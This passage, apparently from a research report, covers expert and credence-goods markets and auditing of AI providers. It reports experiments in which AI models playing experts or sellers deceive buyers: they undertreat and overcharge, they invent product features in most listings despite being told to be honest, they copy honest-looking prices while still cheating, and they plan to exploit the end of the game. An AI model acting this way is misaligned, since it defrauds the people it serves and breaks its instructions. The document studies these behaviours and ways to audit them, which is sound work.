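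State officials also tested about 2,500 cars a year at the roadside, where the result had no consequences for the driver. Comparing the two sets of tests suggests that private inspectors cut the failure rate from about 40 percent to about 20 percent, according to *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*. They could do this by warming up the engine before the test or by examining the emission controls less strictly.

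Stations could also sell repairs for the cars they failed, but losing customers apparently mattered more to them. Failing one more car a month would eventually cost an average station about $98 a month in inspection revenue, more than three times the typical inspection fee.

The behavior of new-car dealers fits this explanation. Dealers did not go easy on cars when a warranty covered the repairs, since the driver then had less reason to mind a failure. Large chains such as Sears also failed more cars than independent garages did. An inspector at a chain gains less from pleasing a customer, because the whole business shares the benefit.

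Drivers could not look up how often each station failed cars, partly because regulators had blocked publication of the figures. This was sensible because the figures would have helped drivers find the most lenient inspector, whereas a public record usually helps buyers avoid bad experts. The state relied instead on undercover officials, who brought in cars that should have failed and cited any station that passed them.

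### Rating agencies and their two audiences

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. The borrower pays for the rating, and investors use it for free. Borrowers want high ratings because these let them borrow more cheaply. But a high rating helps a borrower only if investors believe it. If an agency sells favourable ratings too freely, investors may eventually stop believing them, and borrowers would then have no reason to pay for them.

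Competition may weaken this concern for reputation, as it can for garages. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) studied the growth of Fitch, a third agency, in a market that Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) had dominated. In a typical industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others.

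Where Fitch had a larger share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings were less informative about the bonds. In one estimate, companies with a low S&P rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with a high one when Fitch's share was small, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was large. Becker and Milbourn suggest that competition reduced the future profits that had made accuracy worthwhile. Defaults are also rare and may come years after a rating, so investors are slow to notice that an agency has become less careful.

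In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute this finding. They also used Fitch's market share but used a different method to control for unobserved differences between industries, and they found no relation between that share and the level of ratings. Becker and Milbourn had tried several methods to rule out such differences, so the disagreement depends on statistical choices that are hard for outsiders to settle.

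Evidence on government bonds is mixed as well. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, found that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. Stronger pressure from regulators made agencies less inclined to inflate ratings to win business, so competition may do less harm when regulators watch the agencies closely.

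A more direct test compares rating agencies paid by different parties. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia (2011) of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. This fits the idea that who pays influences the rating, whether or not competition makes the problem worse.

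### Whose trust the verifier needs

Pollution auditors, vehicle inspectors and rating agencies have reputations that affect their income. Reputation makes them accurate only if the people who rely on their verdicts care about it and can take business away from them. California drivers gave their business to lenient inspection stations, and the people who breathed the exhaust had no say in which station a driver used. In Gujarat, the regulator received the audit reports but did not choose the auditors.

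Investors have limited power to discipline rating agencies. Borrowers pay for the ratings, so investors cannot withhold payment, but they can ignore ratings they distrust, which makes those ratings less valuable to borrowers. Regulation weakens this power, because some pension funds are allowed to hold only bonds above a certain rating. A borrower can therefore benefit from a good rating even if investors privately doubt it. A company that AI developers hire to evaluate their models would face similar pressures.

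Duflo and colleagues mention evidence from a related study that, even in Gujarat, auditors with a reputation for accurate reports could charge more. Some plants presumably wanted a report that the regulator would believe, but there were evidently too few of them to keep the other auditors honest.

An auditor may be biased even if the audited party did not choose it. Medicare's auditors earned a share of the payments they corrected, so they had a reason to call a doubtful admission unnecessary. Appeals limited this incentive, because an auditor earned nothing from a decision that was overturned. Even with this incentive, the auditors found no error in 57 percent of their manual reviews in 2011, and found that Medicare had paid too little in another 6 percent. Hospitals still complained, and Medicare paused the programme to evaluate their complaints.

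The Gujarat bonus paid auditors for readings that agreed with an independent measurement. An auditor therefore lost money by understating a plant's pollution and gained nothing by overstating it. Unlike a flat fee, the bonus also rewarded careful work. Such a payment is possible only if someone can measure the same thing again.

### Second opinions

A buyer who pays for a second opinion also relies on it, which removes the conflict of interest in the Gujarat system, though the second expert may still hope to win the job. In theory, the mere possibility of a second opinion should restrain the first expert. *Second Opinions in Markets for Expert Services* (Mimra, Rasch and Waibel, 2016) supports this with a laboratory experiment in which experts overtreated less when customers could pay to consult another one.

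In a field experiment reported in *On the Value of Second Opinions*, Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2021) sent undercover customers to computer repair shops and had some of them reveal another expert's opinion. Revealing the opinion neither increased the share of successful repairs nor lowered the average price.

The two results may be compatible. An expert in the laboratory loses the sale if the customer goes elsewhere and finds a better offer. A customer who brings a shop a broken computer and a diagnosis has already done some searching, and the shop may doubt that he will try another. In that case, the threat of leaving would do more to keep experts honest than the customer's information.

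Real customers may also seek second opinions less often than theory assumes. In California, drivers took more than 90 percent of the cars that failed an inspection back to the same station for the next test, usually on the same day. In the part of Fresno that *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* examines, every station had another within half a mile. Getting the repair done on the spot was probably more convenient than seeking a second opinion. Many drivers waited until their next routine inspection, about two years later, to change stations.

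A buyer who gets a second opinion has to decide what to do if the experts disagree. Suppose that each doctor recommends surgery to 20 percent of the patients who don't need it and fails to recommend it to 20 percent of those who do, and that doctors make these errors independently. The table shows how often a patient would get the wrong treatment under different rules.

| Rule | Unneeded surgery | Needed surgery missed |
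|---|---|---|
| Follow the first doctor | 20% | 20% |
| Have surgery only if two doctors recommend it | 4% | 36% |
| Ask a third doctor if the first two disagree | 10.4% | 10.4% |

Requiring two doctors to agree prevents most overtreatment but nearly doubles undertreatment, so it makes sense when surgery is riskier than waiting. Compared with relying on one doctor, asking a third when the first two disagree reduces both errors, and only 32 percent of patients would need the third opinion. But if all three doctors earn more from surgery, they may all recommend it unnecessarily. If every doctor recommended surgery to everyone, further opinions would add cost but no information.

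Further opinions are also less useful if an interested party can choose them. Becker and Milbourn describe a bond index whose managers used to count a bond as investment grade only if both Moody's and S&P did. From July 2005, they used the middle of the ratings from Moody's, S&P and Fitch. If Moody's and S&P disagreed about whether a bond was investment grade, Fitch's rating now determined how the index classified it. The borrower therefore had a reason to seek a rating from Fitch if it expected a favourable one.

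### When a check is worth its cost

In the standard market, half of buyers need only the cheap service. If experts overtreat 40 percent of them, wasting 4 each time, the average waste is 0.5 × 0.4 × 4 = 0.8 per customer. Checking every job is then worthwhile only if each check costs less than 0.8, even if it prevents all the overtreatment. If checking one job in ten deters just as much, each check can cost up to 8, which is more than the expensive service.

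Deterrence is central to the case for audits. If Medicare's auditors had recovered the same payments without changing what hospitals did, they would still have brought in more than they cost Medicare. But the recovered money would only have moved from hospitals to the government, and society would have paid for the reviews without avoiding any unnecessary care.

The calculation also has to include the expert's costs and the verifier's mistakes. Hospitals spent several times as much on compliance as Medicare spent on auditing. If a verifier wrongly refuses necessary treatment, the loss can exceed the waste that checking prevents. In the standard market, undertreatment loses 6 and overtreatment wastes 4, so one wrongful refusal cancels the gain from preventing 1.5 cases of overtreatment.

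Records make checks cheaper, but the expert being checked often writes the records. Medicare's reviewers read the hospital's records rather than examining the patient, so a hospital might have protected itself by documenting its decisions more persuasively. Shi found no increase in the diagnoses, procedures or charges that hospitals recorded for patients who arrived after midnight, which suggests that hospitals did not respond to that rule by adding to the record. A dishonest expert who controls the only record would still be hard to catch by reviewing it.

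The studies also come from markets where researchers could compare the experts' verdicts with other evidence. Engineers could return to a Gujarat plant within weeks and measure the same chimney, and researchers could look up which borrowers had defaulted. Good checks are probably also easiest to run in such markets. Once a mechanic has thrown away the old cooler, a second mechanic can't tell whether it was cracked, and a patient's recovery doesn't show whether he would have recovered without the operation. The savings in these studies are therefore a poor guide to what audits would achieve where experts leave no reliable record and nobody can measure the need again.

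## Experiments with AI models as experts and buyers

In a simulated market, researchers know exactly what each buyer needs, which they rarely know outside the laboratory. AI models can play the experts, the buyers or both. In these experiments, AI experts usually cheated more than human ones unless they were told to consider the buyer, and private records and verifiability did little to stop the cheating.

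### AI models in the standard market

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Alexander Erlei and Lukas Meub ran the competitive version of the standard market with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 playing all four experts and all four buyers. They varied the experts' goal, telling self-interested experts to maximize their own payoff, fair experts to care only about fairness towards the buyer, and cooperative experts to maximize the combined payoff of expert and buyer. Default experts had no stated goal.

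The first 600 markets lasted a single round. With liability, every buyer entered. Without any safeguard, buyers dealt only with the cooperative experts, whose average prices of {2, 6} just covered their costs.

Under verifiability, default experts posted average prices of {4, 7}, which give the cheap service the larger mark-up. A buyer should therefore expect the cheap service every time and a gain of only 1, less than the outside option of 1.6, yet every buyer entered. Self-interested experts posted {5, 9}, which has equal mark-ups and would leave the buyer 3 if the expert were honest, but no buyer entered. Staying out was the right choice because these experts did intend to cheat, but the buyers' decisions followed the price level rather than the incentives in the mark-ups.

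Erlei and Meub then ran 15 markets, each lasting 16 rounds, for every combination of goal, verifiability and private records. Experts soon cut their prices, and most buyers entered. The table compares the results with those of the students in the original experiment.

| Remedy | Experts | Undertreatment | Overcharging | Reported efficiency | Recalculated efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Students | 73% | 79% | 0.13 | 0.34 |
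| Neither | Default AI | 100% | 62% | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Neither | Self-interested AI | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Reputation | Students | 64% | 62% | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| Reputation | Default AI | 87% | 100% | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Reputation | Self-interested AI | 100% | 95% | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Verifiability | Students | 53% | Impossible | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Verifiability | Default AI | 100% | Impossible | 0.09 | 0.31 |
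| Verifiability | Self-interested AI | 97% | Impossible | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Both | Students | 36% | Impossible | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Both | Default AI | 99% | Impossible | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Both | Self-interested AI | 100% | Impossible | 0.35 | 0.32 |

According to the reported figures, private records without verifiability raised efficiency from 0.47 to 0.78 for default experts but lowered it from 0.50 to 0.19 for self-interested ones. With verifiability alone, efficiency for default experts was 0.09. Erlei and Meub conclude that the effects of these remedies on AI markets are hard to predict.

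However, most of these differences seem to come from the mix of buyers' problems. Nearly all of these experts supplied the cheap service to everyone, so a market's income depended heavily on how many buyers needed the expensive one. About half should have needed it, but the reported incomes imply that the share ranged from about 27 percent for default experts with private records alone to about 60 percent for default experts with verifiability alone. Buyers did not know what they needed, so their choices cannot explain this variation.

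The two studies also measured efficiency differently. Students playing experts received 1.6 if they had no customers, while AI experts received nothing, so an honest trade gained 2.8 in the first case and 4.4 in the second. The last column of the table puts all the markets on the second scale and assumes that half of the buyers need the expensive service. If *t* is the share of buyers who trade, *u* the undertreatment rate and *o* the overtreatment rate, then

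efficiency = *t* × (4.4 − 3*u* − 2*o*) / 4.4.

On this basis, the AI markets did worse than the students' markets in all four conditions. Private records helped both kinds of AI expert a little, and verifiability added little when buyers already had records. These figures give no evidence that the two remedies work better together for AI agents. The students also had an outside option, which may have made them less desperate for customers, and the calculation does not account for how they would have behaved without it.

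### Why the remedies did so little

The AI buyers mostly looked for low prices and did little to punish experts who had cheated them. In the AI markets, an expert with any customers usually served about three of the four buyers, compared with about 1.6 in the students' markets. Private records reduced how often default experts intended to undertreat, by about 6 percentage points without verifiability and 4 points with it. For self-interested experts, the reduction was 1 point or less.

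Price competition also kept verifiability from making experts honest. In completed trades with verifiability alone, default experts charged about 2.7 for the cheap service and posted about 5.5 for the expensive one. They earned 0.7 on the cheap service but would have lost 0.5 on the expensive one, so a buyer who needed the expensive service had almost no chance of getting it.

Verifiability did protect buyers in another way. Without it, experts could post a low price for the cheap service, supply that service and charge the high price. Buyers paid between 3.9 and 4.7 on average for a service worth 5 on average, so most would have done better to stay out of the market. With verifiability the fraud continued, but buyers paid less than 3 and could expect to keep a little over 2.

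The experts' goals mattered much more than either remedy. Fair and cooperative experts undertreated at most 13 percent of the buyers who needed the expensive service, and their markets had reported efficiencies of 0.75 to 0.95. Fair experts overtreated between 25 and 39 percent of the buyers who needed only the cheap service, much like the students who disliked earning less than their customers. Cooperative experts lost money on average without verifiability, so a real business could not keep using them at those prices.

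All of this evidence comes from one model, which newer ones have replaced. The agents had instructions to stay in character and find a strategy for the game, which may have led even default experts to play selfishly. Fifteen markets of identical agents also vary less than fifteen groups of people would, so a small statistical error doesn't show that another model would behave the same way.

### Ratings and guarantees in markets for goods

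Some newer models are better at avoiding dishonest sellers, at least when they learn a product's quality after buying it. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) simulated a used-car market with twelve buyers and twelve sellers. A single fraudster controlled some of the sellers and passed off poor cars as better ones. The sellers used Gemini 3 Flash, and the experiment compared three frontier models as buyers. When nine sellers were fraudulent, those nine earned only 10 to 17 percent of the revenue.

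Honest sellers kept almost perfect ratings, while fraudulent sellers' ratings fell to between 0.4 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The buyers still did not use this difference systematically. They avoided fraud partly by buying less, making about six bids per round when nine sellers were fraudulent and ten when only three were. Each combination of conditions had only three runs.

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a guarantee adds anything to public ratings. GPT-4o played both sellers and buyers. A seller earned 4 dollars from an honest sale of a high-quality product, or 6 dollars by selling a low-quality one as high-quality. A seller could guarantee a claim by staking 8 dollars, which the buyer received if a challenge showed the claim was false. A challenge cost the buyer 1 dollar. Cheating on a guaranteed product is therefore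 no more profitable than honesty if buyers challenge at least a quarter of false claims.

With ratings alone, about 46 of 357 sales per run were fraudulent. Adding the guarantee cut this to 14 of 462. Buyers and sellers both earned more, and quality varied less from round to round. When asked about their plans in the ratings-only market, all the sellers intended to exploit the end of the game. Unlike a bad rating, a guarantee can still deter fraud in the last round, because the seller loses the money immediately.

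These results support adding verification to reputation, but each condition was run only five times and the size of the effect is uncertain. When sellers could also message each other, they made only 7 to 10 fraudulent sales per run under ratings alone, even though the messages described financial pressure. During a simulated price war, the guarantee barely reduced fraud further. Lei and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Mehta and others in which such guarantees reduced cheating by AI sellers dealing with human buyers.

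At a garage, such a guarantee would cover a used cooler sold as new, but not a new cooler the car did not need.

Commercial pressure can also make AI sellers dishonest. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI merchants write product listings and instructed them to be honest. Under competitive pressure, the merchants still invented product features in 63 to 80 percent of listings, depending on the model.

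Their remedy lowers a merchant's rating in response to complaints. If *r* is the current rating from 0 to 1 and *D* the complaint rate, the rating loses

*c* × (1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*),

where *c* sets the overall strength of the penalty. The threshold *τ*, about 7.5 percent in their simulation, spares honest merchants who receive a few mistaken complaints. The factor *λ*, about 3.6, makes the same complaint rate above the threshold cost a merchant with a perfect rating 4.6 times as much as one with the lowest rating. This offsets an assumption that misled buyers are less likely to question a trusted merchant, so that fewer of them complain.

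The penalty shifted sales away from dishonest merchants, but it changed what the merchants wrote mainly when software added a note after their rating fell. The note reminded them to watch their reputation and sales and to reconsider why either might have fallen. Stating the penalty rule in the instructions did not have the same effect. An AI seller may therefore need help connecting a lost sale with the lie that caused it, whereas theory assumes that experts make this connection themselves.

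Yang and colleagues assume that misled buyers complain often enough to stand out from mistaken complaints. This is plausible for a coat that turns out not to be waterproof. But a buyer of vegetables falsely labelled organic may never find out, and then this system has the same weakness as other ratings.

### Human buyers and AI experts

In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei tested how people respond to AI experts. The experiments used a one-round version of the standard market, so no expert had a reputation to protect. About 300 people played buyers facing human experts, and about 600 others faced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instructed to maximize its own side's earnings. A human received whatever the AI expert earned.

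Without safeguards, 66 percent of buyers approached human experts, while 44 to 50 percent approached the AI expert, depending on its version. Buyers had reason to be cautious, since the AI expert supplied the cheap service to everyone and charged the high price, while only about 30 percent of human experts intended to cheat any of their four potential buyers. With liability, buyers were equally willing to approach human and AI experts.

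Erlei measures efficiency as a share of the highest possible income, so a market with no trade would score about 0.27. Without safeguards, markets with human experts reached 0.61 and those with AI experts reached 0.37. With verifiability the figures were 0.65 and 0.39, and with liability both were 0.84. Compared with a market of human experts without safeguards, each group of four buyers earned about 4.5 less with AI experts, while the experts earned about 1.2 more. A selfish business could therefore profit from using an AI expert even though it lowers the market's total income.

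One version of the AI expert also received 300 examples of prices and buyers' choices from the human markets. With verifiability, it posted {4, 8}, which has equal mark-ups and was the second most common price list among human experts. This raised the share of buyers who approached it to 67 percent, about the same as for human experts. It then undertreated everyone who needed the expensive service, although it would have earned just as much by treating them honestly.

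The model therefore violated the assumption behind equal mark-ups, that an indifferent expert chooses the right service, and buyers could not tell this from the prices. Efficiency was only 0.43, compared with 0.65 for human experts. An AI expert can thus learn to set the same prices as honest experts and still be dishonest.

### Disclosing the expert's goal

Erlei also let about 300 human experts delegate their pricing and treatment decisions to the same AI model. In one version, the model always maximized the expert's earnings. In the other, experts could choose its goal from the same four options as in the simulated markets. Most experts delegated in both versions, and being able to choose the goal raised the share who delegated by 6 to 9 percentage points. Self-interest and cooperation were the most popular goals, and about 20 percent of those who delegated chose fairness.

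Another 610 people then played the buyers. They always saw the prices and whether an expert had delegated, but only some saw the AI's goal.

| Goal of the AI | Goal shown to buyers | Buyers who entered, no safeguard | Efficiency, no safeguard | Efficiency, verifiability | Efficiency, liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the expert | Yes | 80% | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Chosen by the expert | No | 66% | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
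| Always self-interest | Yes | 56% | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| Always self-interest | No | 70% | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.91 |

When experts could choose the AI's goal, showing that goal to buyers significantly raised efficiency without safeguards and with verifiability, but not under liability. Disclosure had no such benefit when every AI was self-interested, because it could only deter buyers.

The prices explain much of the effect. Without safeguards, the self-interested AI posted {3, 5} and the cooperative one {4, 8}, so a buyer who saw only the prices might well prefer the self-interested AI. But its buyers could expect to gain nothing, because it always supplied the cheap service and charged 5. The cooperative AI supplied the right service, so its buyers could expect to gain 4 if it billed honestly and 2 even if it always charged the high price. Showing buyers the AIs' goals cut the share who chose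 a self-interested AI from 53 to 11 percent and raised the share who chose a cooperative one from 20 to 58 percent.

Verification can also target the expert's goal, instead of the service supplied, the buyer's need or the result. A buyer who knows the expert's goal can predict how the expert will treat every customer, without an inspector examining each job. A human expert can promise to put customers first but cannot show them the motive. Others can read the instructions given to an AI expert, so those instructions can serve as a commitment.

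That commitment has value only if the disclosure is true. In the experiment, buyers saw the AI's actual goal. Outside it, a garage could advertise a cooperative AI while running a selfish one, and a driver whose cooler was replaced unnecessarily would be unlikely to notice. Erlei expects buyers to treat unregulated disclosures as cheap talk, since every expert would claim the attractive goal. The experts in the study did not know that buyers might see their choice, so they had no reason to choose a goal to impress buyers or to hide a selfish one.

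An AI's conduct may be hard to predict even from a true statement of its goal. In separate simulations with the same model, under verifiability the fair AI intended to undertreat about half of the buyers who needed the expensive service, and under liability the cooperative AI overcharged 92 percent of the time. Overcharging does not reduce the total payoff, so it is consistent with the cooperative AI's goal. An auditor would therefore have to read the AI's instructions and also test how it behaves under the market's actual rules.

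Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) study disclosure of an AI system's quality rather than its goal. They find that people adopt AI less readily when they cannot judge its quality, and that even partial disclosure can improve their decisions.

### Decision aids and the wish to look skilled

Reputation can also affect whether human experts use AI. A doctor who consults a diagnostic program may make fewer mistakes, but patients may conclude that the doctor needed help. *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets* (Erlei and Meub, 2024) tests whether skilled experts avoid such tools for this reason.

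The first experiment had 300 participants, in groups of three experts and three buyers who traded for 25 rounds. Buyers could verify the service and recognise experts they had visited, but they could not see how skilled an expert was. Two experts in each group diagnosed the problem correctly half the time, and the third three-quarters of the time. From the eleventh round, experts could pay 10 coins per round to raise their accuracy to 90 percent. In some groups the payment improved the expert's own skill, while in others it rented an algorithmic aid that the expert was free to ignore. Buyers saw which experts had paid, and each treatment by one of them cost 10 coins more.

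Skilled and unskilled experts were about equally likely to pay for better skills. But only 45 percent of skilled experts rented the algorithm in an average round, compared with 73 percent of unskilled ones. A second experiment produced the same pattern when the market continued after the algorithm became available. When only one round remained, so experts had no future reputation to build, the two types rented it equally often. The difference in rentals came largely from skilled experts who expected buyers to see the algorithm as a sign of low ability.

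Skilled experts who avoided the aid did not necessarily harm buyers in the first experiment. If experts were honest and charged equal mark-up prices, a buyer could expect 57 coins from a skilled expert without the aid and at most 57 from any expert with it, because the fee offset the benefit of greater accuracy. The buyer could expect only 40 from an unskilled expert without the aid. Skilled experts could therefore reasonably leave the aid to unskilled experts. If the aid were cheaper or more accurate, skilled experts who avoided it to protect their reputations would deprive their customers of better diagnoses.

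Better diagnosis also did little to make experts honest. Undertreatment fell from 29 percent before the new technology to 25 percent with the algorithm and 23 percent with skill improvements. Most groups of experts who paid for more accuracy became more likely to post prices that made undertreatment profitable.

Unlike GPT-5.1 in the simulated markets, the human buyers responded to bad service. In the first ten rounds, undertreatment made them about 38 percentage points more likely to switch experts in the next round. After overtreatment, they were only about 5 points more likely to switch, which could be due to chance.

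## Checking what AI providers deliver and charge for

The buyers in that experiment could see when a treatment had failed, but a business that pays an AI provider to summarise thousands of contracts may never learn which summaries were wrong. Most providers charge per token, which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The provider runs the model and counts the tokens, and the customer sees only the answers and the bill.

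AI providers can commit all three frauds. A provider overcharges if it reports more tokens than the model produced, and overtreats if it makes the model reason or write at greater length than the task requires. It can also run a smaller, cheaper model than the one the customer ordered. If the smaller model summarizes a document just as well, the provider has only overcharged. If the summary misses a clause that the larger model would have caught, the provider has also undertreated the customer.

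Customers may never see most of the text they pay for. Many models reason before they answer, and providers bill for this reasoning without showing it. *Token Budgets* (2026), a study of AI agents that overspent, puts the hidden reasoning at 5 to 50 times the length of the visible answer. If the reasoning is ten times as long as the answer, a customer who receives a 500-token answer pays for 5,500 tokens.

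### Misreported tokens

Providers can overcount tokens even in the visible text, because the same words can be divided into tokens in several ways. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that produces "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four ("Da", "ma", "s" and "cus") and charge twice as much. The extra charge would be profit, since the provider's computing costs would not change.

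Competition can increase the temptation to overreport tokens. A provider that advertises half the usual price per token and reports twice as many tokens as it used earns as much per answer as an honest rival. It also attracts customers who compare only advertised prices.

Requiring providers to disclose how likely the model was to choose each token would let customers challenge an implausible token count. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the highest plausible count is computationally hard, but a dishonest provider can overcharge without finding it. In simulations with a small Llama model, a provider that reported only plausible counts could still overcharge by up to 11.2 percent. Under two stricter definitions of "plausible", the maximum overcharge was 1.8 and 0.28 percent. The model's settings produced unusually varied text, which customers might want for creative writing.

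Their preferred remedy is to charge per character. "Damascus" has eight characters however the provider splits it into tokens, and the customer can count them. They prove that if a bill is the sum of a price for each token, the incentive to misreport disappears only when those prices depend on the characters in the text. The price can vary by character, so a provider could charge more for a Chinese character than for a Latin letter.

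A provider could switch to charging by the character by multiplying its token price by its average number of tokens per character. If it charges $10 per million tokens and averages one token for every four characters, the new price is $2.50 per million characters. Its average profit margin stays about the same, but the margin on each answer varies. In a simulation of a provider with a 20 percent margin, 92.4 percent of answers remained profitable. The losses came from text with few characters per token, which was often not in English.

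Charging per character works like verifiability, since it makes the bill match the text the customer received. Artola Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that it does not stop a provider from padding its answers. It also does not help with hidden reasoning, because the customer cannot count those characters. A provider could charge only for the visible characters and include the average cost of reasoning in the price. But it would then save money by making the model reason less, just as a garage with a single price for all repairs saves money by fitting the cheaper part.

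If providers keep charging per token, an auditor can check their counts. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, propose a test that uses the model's own token probabilities. For each answer, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would normally use to produce exactly that text, and subtracts the estimate from the reported count. Call the difference *E*. The auditor keeps a score that starts at 1, and multiplies it after each answer by

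1 + *λE*,

where *λ* sets how strongly each answer affects the score. If the provider is honest, *E* averages zero and the score has no tendency to rise. The auditor flags the provider if the score passes 20, which has at most a 5 percent chance of ever happening to an honest one.

For one model, the researchers set *λ* at 0.07. If a provider added an average of one token per answer and the score grew steadily, the score would pass 20 after about 45 answers. With three extra tokens per answer, it would take about 16. Real scores fluctuate, but in the simulations the test caught dishonest providers within about 70 answers. It flagged no honest providers in 150 audits for each of three models.

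The auditor can also use bills that customers saved before the audit, so a provider gains little by becoming honest once the audit begins. The main obstacle is getting access to the model's probabilities. Anyone can obtain them if the model's weights are public, but for a private model the developer would have to cooperate or a regulator would have to require it.

### Which model answered

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compares ways to detect a substituted model. Asking the model to identify itself reveals its family at best. Software that recognises writing style does better. In earlier research, it distinguished models from different families about 98 percent of the time, and larger from smaller models in the same family about 80 percent of the time. But it did no better than guessing when Cai and colleagues used it to distinguish models from their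 compressed versions, which are cheaper to run.

Test scores barely differed between these versions either. A large Llama model scored 78.2 percent on a general knowledge test, and its compressed version scored 77.8 percent. This suggests that the substitutions hardest to detect often do customers little harm beyond overcharging them.

Another method compares many answers from the provider with answers from a genuine copy of the model. It works poorly if the provider uses a different model for only some of the answers. In one test, when one answer in five came from a compressed version of the model, the method flagged a difference no more often than it would have by chance.

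Token probabilities give stronger evidence, because even small changes to a model affect them. But the auditor needs a copy of the model for comparison, and the provider must disclose the probabilities. The probabilities also differ slightly between honest providers, because providers use different hardware and software.

Cai and colleagues consider trusted hardware the most robust solution. A special processor isolates the computation and issues cryptographic evidence of which software and model it ran. The customer then has to trust the processor's manufacturer instead of the provider. Using this hardware reduced the number of tokens a busy server processed per second by less than 3 percent, but it only helps if providers choose to install it.

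### What audits of resellers found

Most of the evidence from real services concerns resellers, which offer access to other companies' models. Researchers can send the same request to a reseller and to the official service and compare the results.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models at each of three unofficial resellers. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers most resembled those of a different model from the one advertised. The method wrongly flagged 3 percent of honest services in a controlled test, so the expected number of false alarms among 24 is less than one. One reseller charged the full official price for GPT-5, but its answers most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

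In four of the 11 mismatches, however, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered, so careless routing may explain some of the results. Zhang and colleagues stress that a match to a different model is evidence of substitution but doesn't prove it.

Even the right model can give poor answers. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the genuine model, but they answered only about 37 percent of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84 percent for the official service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers reduced the model's reasoning to save money. That would be undertreatment, and a check of the model's identity would not reveal it.

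In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 resellers of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They asked each reseller 25 knowledge questions per model, five times each, and compared its accuracy with the official service's. Nine resellers did significantly worse on at least one model. They were seven of the ten cheapest and two of the other ten, but the difference between those groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Zhang and colleagues also found no clear relationship between price and accuracy, so paying more is not a reliable safeguard.

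Five of the resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. On one question the official service counted 36 input tokens, while three resellers reported about 4,400. All five also gave less accurate answers in both rounds of testing. Wu and colleagues could check the account balance at only one of the five, and that reseller had charged them for the extra tokens.

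The resellers may have added long instructions to every request, which would be overtreatment unless the customer wanted them, or they may have reported tokens that did not exist, which would be overcharging. At the six resellers whose balances Wu and colleagues could check, the charges matched the reported tokens and listed prices to the cent, so a customer who checked only the arithmetic would have found nothing wrong.

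These audits therefore found unexplained charges and probable substitution, but did not establish that any reseller intended to deceive. The evidence for dividing words into extra tokens comes only from simulations, which show that the fraud would be possible and profitable. The reseller audits also could not show whether the official services bill accurately, because the researchers used those services as the standard.

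Large developers have reputations to protect, but Artola Velasco and colleagues doubt that this is enough to keep them honest, noting that carmakers falsified emissions data despite the risk to their reputations. Small resellers have less to lose. Of the 17 that Zhang and colleagues identified, 15 were run by individuals who did not clearly say who they were, and four had closed before the researchers finished writing.

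### What each check can establish

Some proposed checks would build evidence into the bill. In *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) consider AI agents that buy from several services through a broker. The broker's bill could count one genuine call twice or charge for a call from another task. In their system, providers sign a receipt for each call, and an auditor can match the receipts to the bill. But Wu and colleagues point out that a signature on a token count does not show that the count was correct.

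| Check | What it can establish | Access needed | Errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-count audit | Whether the count is too high for the visible text | The model's token probabilities | At most 5% false alarms; caught the simulated frauds | Up to about 70 answers, plus computing |
| Comparison with official counts | Whether a reseller reports extra input | Accounts with both services | Cannot show why the counts differ | Sending each request twice |
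| Signed receipts | Whether each charge matches one genuine call | The provider's cooperation | Only as accurate as the signed records | 54–66 milliseconds per request |
| Model fingerprint | Which known model the answers most resemble | Answers and a database of known models | 3% false alarms, 5% missed | At least 24 requests |
| Comparison of many answers | Whether the answers differ from the genuine model's | Answers from both | 4.7% false alarms, 18.7% missed | Hundreds of requests |
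| Knowledge questions | Whether the answers are less accurate than the official service's | Answers from both | No false alarms in 2,000 simulations; misses depend on the substitute | About 135 requests to each service |
| Token probabilities | Whether the model matches a reference copy | The provider's disclosure and a copy of the model | Honest services differ slightly | Running the copy |
| Trusted hardware | Which model and software ran | Installation by the provider | Depends on the manufacturer's honesty and skill | 3% fewer tokens per second on a busy server, 15% fewer with one user |

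The error rates come from tests in which the researchers knew the right answer, and may be higher in practice. The knowledge questions, for instance, detected every simulated case in which a cheaper model answered all the requests, but only 78 percent of cases in which GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper relative of GPT-6 Astra, answered half of them.

### Who checks safety claims

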